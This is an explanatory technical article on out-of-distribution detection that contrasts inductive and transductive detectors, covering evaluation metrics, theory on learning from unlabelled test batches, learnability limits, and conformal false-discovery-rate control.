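# Transductive and inductive out-of-distribution detection: what access to the unlabelled test set changes

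## The two settings and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal will still name one of the ten when shown a car. A detector running alongside the classifier should flag the car so that a person can look at it or the system can decline to answer. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), or "nominal" in the statistics literature. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), also called novelties, outliers or anomalies depending on the field.

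Most detectors are inductive, which means they are fixed before any test input arrives and score each input on its own. A transductive detector takes a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, a mix of ID and OOD, and uses the batch as evidence when scoring each input in it. A hospital looking for a new disease in its X-rays could use either kind, scoring each image as it is taken or scoring a week's images together.

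### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all detectors compute a score S(x) that ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they look, then compare it with a threshold λ. In the widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write the rule as "OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise ID". Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means the input looks familiar.

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs, with high scores meaning suspicious:

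| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 15 |

The usual summary of the ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives 400 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The fifteen OOD inputs at 0.9 outrank all twenty ID inputs, which gives 300 correctly ordered pairs. The other five outrank only the twelve ID inputs at 0.1, which adds 60. The AUROC is therefore 360/400, or 0.90. Calculating it requires no threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the choice of positive class doesn't matter either, because swapping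 the classes and flipping the sign of the score does not change the AUROC.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It can change with the choice of positive class, even when the scores are identical. If ID is positive, 19 of the 20 ID inputs must be accepted. This puts the threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, where five OOD inputs are also accepted, for an FPR95 of 25%. If OOD is positive, 19 of the 20 OOD inputs must be flagged. This lowers the threshold to between 0.2 and 0.4, where eight ID inputs are also flagged, for an FPR95 of 40%.

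Both conventions are common. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, while Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive. Both teams tested the same simple baseline on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and reported an FPR95 of 34.7% and 34.9% respectively. The figures are close only by coincidence, because they measure different errors. The first is the share of OOD images accepted as ID, for one OOD dataset, and the second is the share of ID images flagged as OOD, averaged over several OOD datasets. The convention can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) counts ID as positive, and its successor, version 1.5, counts OOD as positive. The true negative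 rate at 95%, which is 100% minus FPR95, is ambiguous in the same way.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how common OOD inputs are. In the example, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags 5% of ID and 75% of OOD inputs. Given 2,000 inputs of which 20 are OOD, it flags 15 OOD inputs and 99 ID inputs, so about seven in eight flags are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the base rate. The share of a batch that is OOD is its contamination rate, written π. For an inductive detector, π affects only how useful the flags are. A transductive detector learns from the batch, so π can also change the scores themselves, and with them the AUROC.

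### Two scores that need no test inputs

The baseline in both of those experiments is the classifier's highest class probability. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat an input as suspicious when the largest of these probabilities is low. The probabilities are poor measures of confidence in absolute terms. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The top probability still ranks inputs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

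Another score is distance from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) pass every training image through the network and scale the activations of its second-to-last layer to unit length, which gives each image a point in feature space. A test image's score is its distance to the k-th nearest of those points (k = 50 for CIFAR-10). They set the threshold so that about 95% of ID data passes, which requires no OOD examples. On one CIFAR-10 classifier and five OOD datasets, this score let through 29% of OOD images on average, compared with 58% when the score was the highest class probability.

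Such averages depend heavily on what the detector has to find. Zhang and colleagues separate far OOD, such as house numbers or textures shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, from near OOD, which closely resembles the training data. With a better-trained feature space, Sun and colleagues' detector let through 11% of images on average from the same five datasets, but 39% from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar-looking photographs. Inductive detectors have the most room to improve on near OOD, so a batch might be worth having there.

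### Levels of access to the test inputs

D denotes the training data, and U denotes an unlabelled batch of test inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The two settings differ in which data a detector's score may depend on.

**Inductive detection** uses no test inputs other than the input x being scored, so the score is a function S(x; D). Everything that depends only on D can be computed in advance, and x can be scored as soon as it has gone through the network. The same image gets the same score regardless of the other test inputs.

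In **semi-supervised detection**, the detector learns from a batch U and then judges new inputs. The score is S(x; D, U), where x lies outside U. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, gave this setting its standard form. They assume that the batch comes from the mixture (1 − π)P₀ + πP₁, where P₀ is the ID distribution and P₁ the OOD distribution, and that the learner knows neither distribution nor π. The goal is a detector that can classify any later input. Someone must collect the batch and train the detector on it before it can be used, but it can then classify each new input immediately. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, describe a hospital that retrains its detector each weekend on the week's X-rays and uses it during the following week to find more cases of the same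 new disease. In their main experiments, they score the detector on held-out images with the same proportions of ID and OOD as the batch.

In **transductive detection**, the detector learns from and scores the same batch, x₁, …, xₙ, and doesn't have to score any other input. It may compare the batch with D, look for clusters, retrain a network on both, or use the batch to choose its threshold. No input gets a score until the whole batch has arrived and the computation has finished. Each score also depends on the rest of the batch: an unusual X-ray may be missed in a week when it is the only one of its kind, but detected in a week with forty like it. Blanchard and colleagues note that a semi-supervised detector can always be applied to the batch it learned from, so the two settings often share an algorithm and differ only in which inputs count towards the result.

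In **test-time adaptation**, the detector sees the test inputs once, in order, and must score each one when it arrives. The score of the t-th input may depend on D and on x₁, …, xₜ, but not on later inputs. The earliest inputs gain almost nothing from adaptation, and a different order of arrival can give different scores. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates such test-time methods from "post-hoc" ones, which score a trained model's outputs and learn nothing from the test samples. *OODD* (2025), which updates a dictionary during testing, is a recent example of a test-time method.

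Papers use the names of these settings inconsistently. Țifrea and colleagues warn that "semi-supervised novelty detection" has also meant training on ID data alone, or training with some labelled novelties. The data a detector had access to and the inputs it was scored on are safer guides to its setting than the name its paper uses.

### Labelled outliers are a different kind of help

A detector can also learn from examples that someone has marked as OOD. In Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues take these examples from a large, miscellaneous image collection unrelated to the test set. They fine-tune a classifier to stay accurate on its own classes while spreading its probability evenly over all classes for images from the collection. They remove any overlap with the test outliers and do not tune for particular ones. For CIFAR-10, this cut the false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% with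 95% of OOD images caught. The detector is still inductive because it is fixed before testing and judges inputs one at a time.

How much known outliers help depends on how closely they resemble the unknown ones. Țifrea and colleagues trained on half the classes of a dataset and treated the other half as OOD. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 0.82, about level with the 0.80 of a plain ensemble, a set of separately trained classifiers that had seen no outliers. It scored lower than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 (0.74 against 0.78) and on house numbers (0.85 against 0.92). The known outliers were miscellaneous web images, which evidently carry little information about how one digit differs from another.

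Tuning on labelled samples of the test OOD data, however, amounts to supervision. The best-known case is ODIN, by Liang and colleagues. It improves the highest-class-probability score by rescaling the classifier's outputs with a temperature and making a small change, of size ε, to the pixels. For each OOD dataset, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested on the remaining images. On one dataset, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

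Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning appears not to matter. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) finds the opposite for ε, whose best value changes with the OOD dataset even when the ID data stay fixed, and a badly chosen value can make ODIN perform worse than the plain baseline. The practice of tuning on OOD data matters more than this disagreement, because a deployed system has no labelled sample of the OOD inputs it will meet. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another that the method has never seen. Existing methods were less accurate under that rule, and close to chance on larger, more realistic images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) does not tune on OOD data at all, and Zhang and colleagues now use different classes for their validation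 and test outliers.

### Why unlabelled test inputs are not leaked labels

A detector can train on the unlabelled test set without leakage in the ordinary sense, because it never sees the labels used to score it. Klüttermann and Müller make this defence of their own method in *Deep Transductive Outlier Detection*. The method raises the scores of all test inputs, whether or not they are OOD. Any separation between OOD and in-distribution inputs therefore has to come from the inputs themselves, and a user with a real batch could run the same procedure.

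A detector can still use the labels indirectly. This happens when a researcher picks the number of training rounds by looking at the test AUROC, or gives the detector the true value of π. Țifrea and colleagues mark two of the batch-based methods in their comparison because one tunes its settings on test OOD data and the other requires the OOD share in advance.

Even a clean transductive result measures something different from an inductive one. Klüttermann and Müller accept that a model specialised to one test set will generalise less well to new data. A transductive detector also learns from the benchmark's mix of data. If half the test set is OOD, as in the main experiments of Țifrea and colleagues, the detector has thousands of OOD examples to learn from, whereas the mix has no effect on how an inductive detector scores each example. Ranking the two in one table is fair only for a user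 who will have a similar batch.

### Vapnik's case for transduction

The word "transductive" and the main philosophical argument for the approach come from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. He argues in the lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* that someone solving a problem should not solve a more general one as an intermediate step. For example, a person who needs labels for 634 particular molecules does not need a function that labels every possible molecule. Vapnik (2006), in *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, adds a mathematical reason. On a finite set of points, all functions that label those points alike count as one, so the learner chooses among finitely many options and can inspect them before finding out which points carry labels. The standard proofs of how well inductive learning generalises first bound the error on a second finite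 sample, then loosen that bound to cover the whole distribution. Vapnik's main example is a drug-discovery contest with those 634 test molecules, where a support vector machine scored 74.5% inductively and 82.3% when it also used the unlabelled test inputs.

Vapnik's argument applies only in part to OOD detection. It assumes labelled examples of every class and a single distribution for training and test inputs, whereas an OOD detector has examples of ID inputs only and is needed because the test distribution may differ. His main example also departs from the single-distribution assumption, since 2.2% of the training molecules were active, compared with 23.7% of the test molecules. Some of the gain may therefore have come from seeing a changed population, which is closer to OOD detection than to his theory. Mohri's lecture slides call transduction a "seemingly more favorable scenario" and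 ask whether one can provably benefit from it. For OOD detection, the case has to rest on what can be learned about P₁ from a mixed batch, which Vapnik's argument does not address.

### Whether a batch contains OOD inputs, and which ones they are

With a batch, we can ask whether it contains any OOD inputs, a question that makes no sense for a single input. Blanchard and colleagues treat this as a test of whether π = 0, and identify it with the two-sample problem in statistics, the problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Labelling each input is a separate problem, and either can be easy while the other is hard.

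If the earlier detector, which flags 5% of ID and 75% of OOD inputs, is given 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, it will flag about 570. With no OOD inputs, it would flag about 500, with a standard deviation of 22. The excess is more than three standard deviations, so provided the 5% rate is known accurately, the batch almost certainly contains OOD inputs. However, about 495 of the 570 flagged inputs are ID. A hospital with similar results could suspect an outbreak but could not tell which patients have the disease. If the only OOD input were instead a single image of pure static, any reasonable score would pick it out, but the total number of flags would stay close to 500.

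## Theory: what unlabelled inputs reveal about unfamiliar ones

Besides counting flags, a hospital that suspects an outbreak can compare this week's batch of X-rays with the training data. If one kind of X-ray is far more common in the batch, the patients it comes from are more likely to have the new disease. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, stated this idea as a theorem, and Blanchard and colleagues developed it the following year. They showed that a detector that learns to tell the batch from the training data also learns the best possible test for OOD inputs.

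### Comparing the batch with the training data

Let h₀ be the density of ID inputs and h₁ the density of OOD inputs. Suppose a detector may flag at most a share α of ID inputs, which limits its false positive rate to α if OOD is the positive class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most OOD inputs within that limit flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, h₁(x)/h₀(x). The training data give an estimate of h₀, but nobody has a sample from h₁ alone.

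The batch does contain inputs from h₁. Its density is hX = (1 − π)h₀ + πh₁, and dividing by h₀ gives

hX(x)/h₀(x) = (1 − π) + π · h₁(x)/h₀(x).

As long as π is above zero, the left-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio, so the two ratios rank inputs in the same order. If each has a threshold that flags a share α of ID inputs, they flag the same inputs. The left-hand side involves only the batch and the training data, and the user has samples of both. The user doesn't need to know π, because it affects the size of the left-hand side but not the ranking.

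The detector can therefore be an ordinary two-class classifier, with the training data as one class and the whole batch as the other. Many inputs in the second class are ID, but they don't change the ranking because they follow the same density as the training data and so add the same constant, 1 − π, to the ratio for every input.

For example, suppose the ID inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD inputs also have mean 0, but their standard deviation is 0.1, and they make up a tenth of the batch.

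| | x = 0 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ID density h₀ | 0.399 | 0.004 |
| OOD density h₁ | 3.99 | practically 0 |
| Likelihood ratio h₁/h₀ | 10 | practically 0 |
| Batch ratio hX/h₀ | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A density rule, which flags low-density inputs, would flag x = 3, where there are practically no OOD inputs, and accept x = 0, where just over half of the batch inputs are OOD. At a 5% false positive rate, the ratio test flags everything within 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of OOD inputs. The density rule flags everything more than 1.96 from zero and catches essentially none. The AUROC is 0.94 for the ratio test and 0.06 for the density rule.

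A single OOD input near zero would look ordinary. But in a batch of 1,000, about 92 inputs fall within 0.063 of zero, compared with 50 if the whole batch were ID. The classifier learns from this surplus.

The batch does not determine π without further assumptions. A batch with 10% of its inputs from the narrow distribution has the same density as one that is 20% OOD, if half of those OOD inputs look exactly like ID inputs. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even unlimited data could not distinguish the two descriptions. Both give the same ranking, so detection does not require choosing between them.

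Unlabelled data matter more in OOD detection than in ordinary classification because the unlabelled batch is the detector's only evidence about P₁. A learner with labelled examples of both classes can approach the best classifier from those examples alone, and adding unlabelled data speeds up its learning slightly at most.

The argument requires the ID inputs in the batch to follow the training distribution. If they have drifted, the classifier will detect the drift too. Suppose the ID mean has moved from 0 to 0.2 and only 1% of the batch is OOD. The ratio is 1.07 at the OOD cluster (x = 0) and 1.45 at x = 2, so the detector ranks some ordinary ID inputs above the cluster.

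### The assumption behind flagging low density

An inductive detector can estimate h₀ but not hX. If h₁ is constant, the inputs with the lowest h₀ are also those with the highest likelihood ratio h₁/h₀. Flagging low-density inputs is therefore optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region that ID inputs occupy. According to Blanchard and colleagues, most work on novelty detection makes this assumption implicitly.

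The density rule also gives the right order when h₁ is not exactly uniform, provided that h₁/h₀ rises wherever h₀ falls, as when the OOD inputs have the same mean as the ID inputs but a larger spread. But this too is an assumption about h₁, and ID data cannot confirm it.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, describe anomalies as "not concentrated". This description is reasonable for a broken sensor that might return any reading, but poor for a new disease, which produces many similar X-rays.

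*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that uniformity also depends on how the inputs are encoded. A reversible change of coordinates keeps all the information in the data, but it changes the density by stretching some regions and squeezing others. In the example, we could replace each x by the share of ID inputs below it. Then 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.9987, and the ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is now 1 everywhere, so the density rule cannot rank one input above another. Other changes of coordinates can reverse the original ranking. The batch ratio is still 1.9 and 0.9 at the two points, because the change rescales both densities by the same factor at each point.

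Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection relies on strong assumptions that its users should state. A well-chosen representation can make low density a useful sign that an input is OOD, but that choice encodes prior knowledge about what OOD inputs look like.

### How much an imperfect classifier loses

A real classifier only approximates the ratio hX/h₀. Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues limits the damage. Let R₀ be the share of ID inputs that a classifier flags and R₁ the share of OOD inputs that it misses. The share of the batch that it accepts is

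RX = πR₁ + (1 − π)(1 − R₀).

The learner can estimate R₀ and RX from its two samples, but not R₁. The theorem compares the classifier with the best one available at a false positive rate of α. Let LX be the excess share of the batch that the classifier accepts, and L₁ the excess share of OOD inputs that it misses. If its false positive rate is at most α + ε, then

L₁ ≤ (LX + (1 − π)ε)/π.

This assumes that some available classifier has a false positive rate of exactly α and the lowest possible miss rate, which the learner can ensure by choosing randomly between classifiers where necessary. With LX and ε both equal to 0.01, the bound gives:

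| OOD share π | Bound on the excess miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1.99 |

A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound becomes empty just below π = 2%.

A tighter proof could not remove the factor 1/π, because the two sides are equal when the false positive rate is exactly α. If 1% of a batch is OOD, a classifier can miss every OOD input while accepting at most one percentage point too much of the batch. Rare OOD inputs can still be easy to find if they look nothing like the training data, because LX may then be tiny.

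Theorem 2 says how the errors shrink with more data. It covers a learner that picks from a fixed set of classifiers. The learner chooses the one that accepts the least of the batch while flagging no more than about a share α of the training inputs. Let V be the VC dimension of the set, a measure of its flexibility. With m training inputs and n batch inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

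L₁ ≤ (c/π)(e(m) + e(n)), where e(k) = √((V log k − log δ)/k)

and c is a fixed constant. The false positive rate exceeds α by at most a similar term, without the factor 1/π.

Because the bound adds e(m) and e(n), a huge batch cannot make up for a small training set. If π is halved, the same guarantee requires roughly four times as much data. If V = 10, δ = 0.05 and π = 0.1, the bound is about 1.95c with 10,000 inputs in each sample and 0.24c with a million. Bounds like this are usually very loose, so experiments are a better guide to how large a batch must be.

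The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that, as both samples grow, the miss rate approaches the best that the set of classifiers allows, whatever the OOD distribution. If the set also grows suitably with the data, the miss rate approaches the best that any classifier could achieve. Strictly, the theorem is about semi-supervised detection, since it concerns new inputs. A transductive version needs one more term, for the gap between error rates on the batch and in the population.

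Finding the best classifier in a set is often computationally infeasible. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds for a method suited to neural networks. The method first trains a classifier on ID data. For each input in the batch, it computes the gradient, which describes how the network's weights would change if it trained on that input with its own predicted label. It then subtracts the average ID gradient from each batch gradient and finds the direction along which the resulting differences are largest overall. Inputs that lie far along this direction become candidate OOD examples, and a second classifier learns to separate them from the ID data.

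Given enough data, the first step's error rates fall to a small amount proportional to the lowest achievable error on ID data. This guarantee holds only if the discrepancy between the batch and the ID data reaches a minimum, which is higher when the ID classes are harder to learn. Theorem 1 has no such requirement, but it provides no method for finding a good classifier.

### A batch with no OOD inputs

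If π = 0, the batch and the training data come from the same distribution. A classifier trained to separate them can do no better than chance, and Blanchard and colleagues found AUROCs near 0.5 in this case. This matters little for a transductive detector, because the batch contains no OOD inputs to miss. But a semi-supervised detector trained on a week of inputs without the new disease learns nothing from them about how to recognise it the next week.

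Their solution is a hybrid that falls back on the density rule. It adds a small share p of artificial points to the batch, spread uniformly over a region that contains all ID inputs, and then trains the classifier as before. If the batch has no OOD inputs, the two samples differ only in the artificial points, so the classifier learns to flag low density, an equivalence that Steinwart and colleagues had studied. If the batch has many OOD inputs, they outweigh the artificial points.

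In the running example, suppose artificial points between −5 and 5 make up 1% of the modified batch. The ratio of batch density to ID density becomes:

| OOD share before adding points | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 1.22 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 1.88 | 1.12 | 8.4 |

With no OOD inputs, the ratio rises steadily with distance from zero, as under the density rule. With 10% OOD inputs, the detector can flag both the cluster at zero and extreme values. Inputs beyond about 3.5 in either direction still rank above the cluster, but only about 0.05% of ID inputs lie that far out, so flagging them uses very few of the allowed false positives.

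Theorem 3 quantifies the trade-off in choosing p. When π = 0, the excess miss rate on uniformly distributed OOD inputs is at most (LX + (1 − p)ε)/p, where LX now refers to the modified batch. This favours a large p. When π is positive, the excess miss rate on the real OOD inputs is at most (LX + (1 − π)(1 − p)ε + p)/(π(1 − p)), which favours a small p.

If LX = 0.01 and ε = 0, setting p = 1% gives a bound of 1.00 for an all-ID batch and 0.20 for a batch with 10% OOD inputs. At p = 10%, the bounds are 0.10 and 1.22, respectively. At p = 3%, they are 0.33 and 0.41, so both guarantees are informative but weak. As the samples grow, p should shrink more slowly than the classifier's errors. The artificial points need not be uniformly distributed, so a user with some idea of what OOD inputs look like can choose a distribution that reflects it.

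### What ID data alone can teach

A better inductive method would still need assumptions about the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.1, the density rule's AUROC would rise from 0.06 to 0.70, and that of the opposite rule, which flags the values nearest zero, would fall from 0.94 to 0.30. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner cannot use them to choose between the rules. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

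In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when OOD detection can be learned from ID data alone. They considered collections of pairs, each made up of an ID and an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable for a collection if some algorithm that sees only ID data approaches the lowest error its set of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

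They show that overlap between ID and OOD inputs makes this impossible under mild conditions. One reason is that the best classifier depends on π. In the example with narrow OOD data, the rule with the fewest total errors flags inputs within 0.22 of zero when π = 0.5 and within 0.05 when π = 0.1. When π = 0.05, it flags nothing. An algorithm that sees only ID data cannot determine which of these rules is best.

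Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that learning across all non-overlapping pairs is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a 32 × 32 colour photograph has 256³⁰⁷² possible values. A learner could in principle accept only the images in its training set, but any training set would contain just a minute fraction of the possible images.

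These results concern total error, which depends on π. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. Not knowing the OOD distribution is therefore enough on its own to prevent learning.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider a set of classifiers that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, with all OOD inputs equal to that excluded number. The set has a VC dimension of 1, so ordinary supervised learning would be easy. But any finite ID sample leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and a learner cannot tell from it which one to exclude. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that a finite VC dimension would suffice when a perfect classifier exists. A batch would quickly reveal the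 excluded number, because with π = 0.1 it would make up about a tenth of the batch despite being absent from the training data.

They also show that no inductive learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every non-overlapping pair. At π = 0.1 this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from never flagging anything.

Both teams also identify assumptions that make inductive detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri pair several of them with a rule that works:

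| Assumption | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from all ID inputs | Accept inputs within τ of a training input |
| No overlap, and the OOD density varies smoothly | Accept inputs very close to a training input |
| No overlap, and the ID density varies smoothly | Accept inputs where the estimated ID density is high enough |
| No overlap, and the ID inputs have a density on a convex region | Accept inputs inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region containing them |

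Under each assumption, enough ID data bring the error close to zero. In the first three cases, if the size of the ID region has a known limit, one sample size works for every distribution. In the convex case, no single sample size works for every distribution, at least in two or more dimensions.

The first assumption describes far OOD. Fang and colleagues note that if the space of possible inputs is also bounded and closed, the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues approaches the best achievable accuracy. All four assumptions exclude overlap, which may be common in near OOD. The uniform assumption allows overlap, but it guarantees only the best possible ranking, which may still contain many errors. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties like these.

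### Whether the usual scores measure the right thing

Many image detectors reuse a classifier trained to tell the ID classes apart instead of estimating h₀ directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this causes a further problem, because the resulting scores do not measure the probability that an input came from another distribution. A distance in feature space measures how unusual the network's representation of the input is, and the highest class probability measures how strongly the network favours one ID class over the others.

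Training a classifier rewards only features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from each class while allowing for the spread of ID features, separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

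Scores based on class probabilities can misclassify both ID and OOD images. Classifiers have low confidence on photographs with several objects, even when the photographs are ID. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, such scores separated these ID photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also about as confident on OOD images of striped textures as on ID images. Across 14 networks, thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

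More ID data will not necessarily improve OOD detection. Some detectors train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights, and flag inputs on which the resulting predictions differ. As ID data accumulate, the plausible models converge and these differences fade, even though OOD inputs are as common as before.

The team trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD features, to find out how much of the problem comes from the features. Even the oracle made errors on the harder OOD datasets. With a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on near OOD images was still more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.

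Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular OOD data. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an inductive detector has no basis for choosing which to keep. A batch contains examples of the relevant OOD inputs, so a classifier trained on it could learn which directions matter. The classifier cannot recover distinctions that the network's features have lost, but retraining the network on the batch might restore them.

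A perfect density model would not solve the problem. In one of their examples, the ID inputs have mean 0, the OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it assigns high OOD scores to very low values, although nearly all of them are ID. A deliberately wrong model with its mean far below zero reaches 0.92, because its OOD scores rise with the input value.

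Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input is OOD. For an input from a batch, this probability is πh₁/hX, which equals 1 − (1 − π)h₀/hX. It rises with hX/h₀, so a classifier that separates the batch from the training data ranks inputs by this probability.

They also consider adding an extra class for OOD inputs, which, like Outlier Exposure, depends on representative examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. They think it is unrealistic to expect representative examples in many applications, such as driving, because the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

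That objection applies to semi-supervised detection, where a batch collected last week may not contain a disease that appears next week. In transductive detection, the OOD inputs in the batch are the ones the detector has to find, so they are always representative, although there may be too few to learn from.

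## Theory: decisions made for a whole batch

A batch can improve decisions even when every score comes from an inductive detector, because the right threshold depends on how many inputs are OOD, which can't be determined from a single input. Suppose 50 inputs in a batch of 1,000 are OOD, and a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches 40 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 950 ID inputs, so over half of its flags are wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would flag about 480 of them and 20 ID inputs, so 4% of its flags would be wrong. Someone who can tolerate one wrong flag in ten therefore needs a stricter threshold for the first batch but not for the second.

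### Limiting the share of wrong flags

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID. If a procedure flags R inputs and V of them are ID, the FDR is the average of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when R = 0. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to limit the FDR with any inductive score.

Their method first converts each score into a conformal p-value. The user sets aside n ID inputs, called the calibration set, that played no part in training the detector. If high scores are suspicious, the p-value of a test input is

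p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high)/(n + 1).

For example, if 37 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a test image, its p-value is 38/1,000, or 0.038. An ID test input is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration inputs, so the chance that its p-value is t or less is at most t. This requires the ID inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution.

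The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method from 1995, then sets the threshold. For m test inputs and a target FDR of α, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with αk/m, for every k.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no greater than αk/m, and flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Here are the five smallest p-values in a batch of ten, with a target of 10%:

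| Rank k | p-value | Limit αk/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags the four inputs with the smallest p-values, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. The decisions are transductive even though the scores are not, because each decision depends on the other p-values in the batch. For example, if the other nine p-values were all above 0.2, the procedure would not flag the input at 0.038.

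The procedure estimates the share of flags that are wrong at each cut-off. In a batch of m inputs, at most about mt ID inputs should have p-values of t or less. If R inputs in total have such p-values, the share of wrong flags is at most about mt/R, and the procedure picks the loosest cut-off where this estimate is no more than α. In the opening example, the estimate at the 5% threshold is 50/87, or 57%, with 50 OOD inputs. With 600, it is 50/500, which just meets a 10% target.

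The true share in that case is 4%. The estimate is higher because it treats all 1,000 inputs as ID. Bates and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most (1 − π)α, which is also 4% here. They show that Storey's correction, which estimates π from the batch and loosens the threshold accordingly, still keeps the FDR below α.

The proof must account for the p-values all sharing one calibration set. If that set contains few high scores, every test input gets a lower p-value. The p-values are therefore positively dependent, which does not invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure but can invalidate other tests. Fisher's method, for example, combines all the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a version designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20%.

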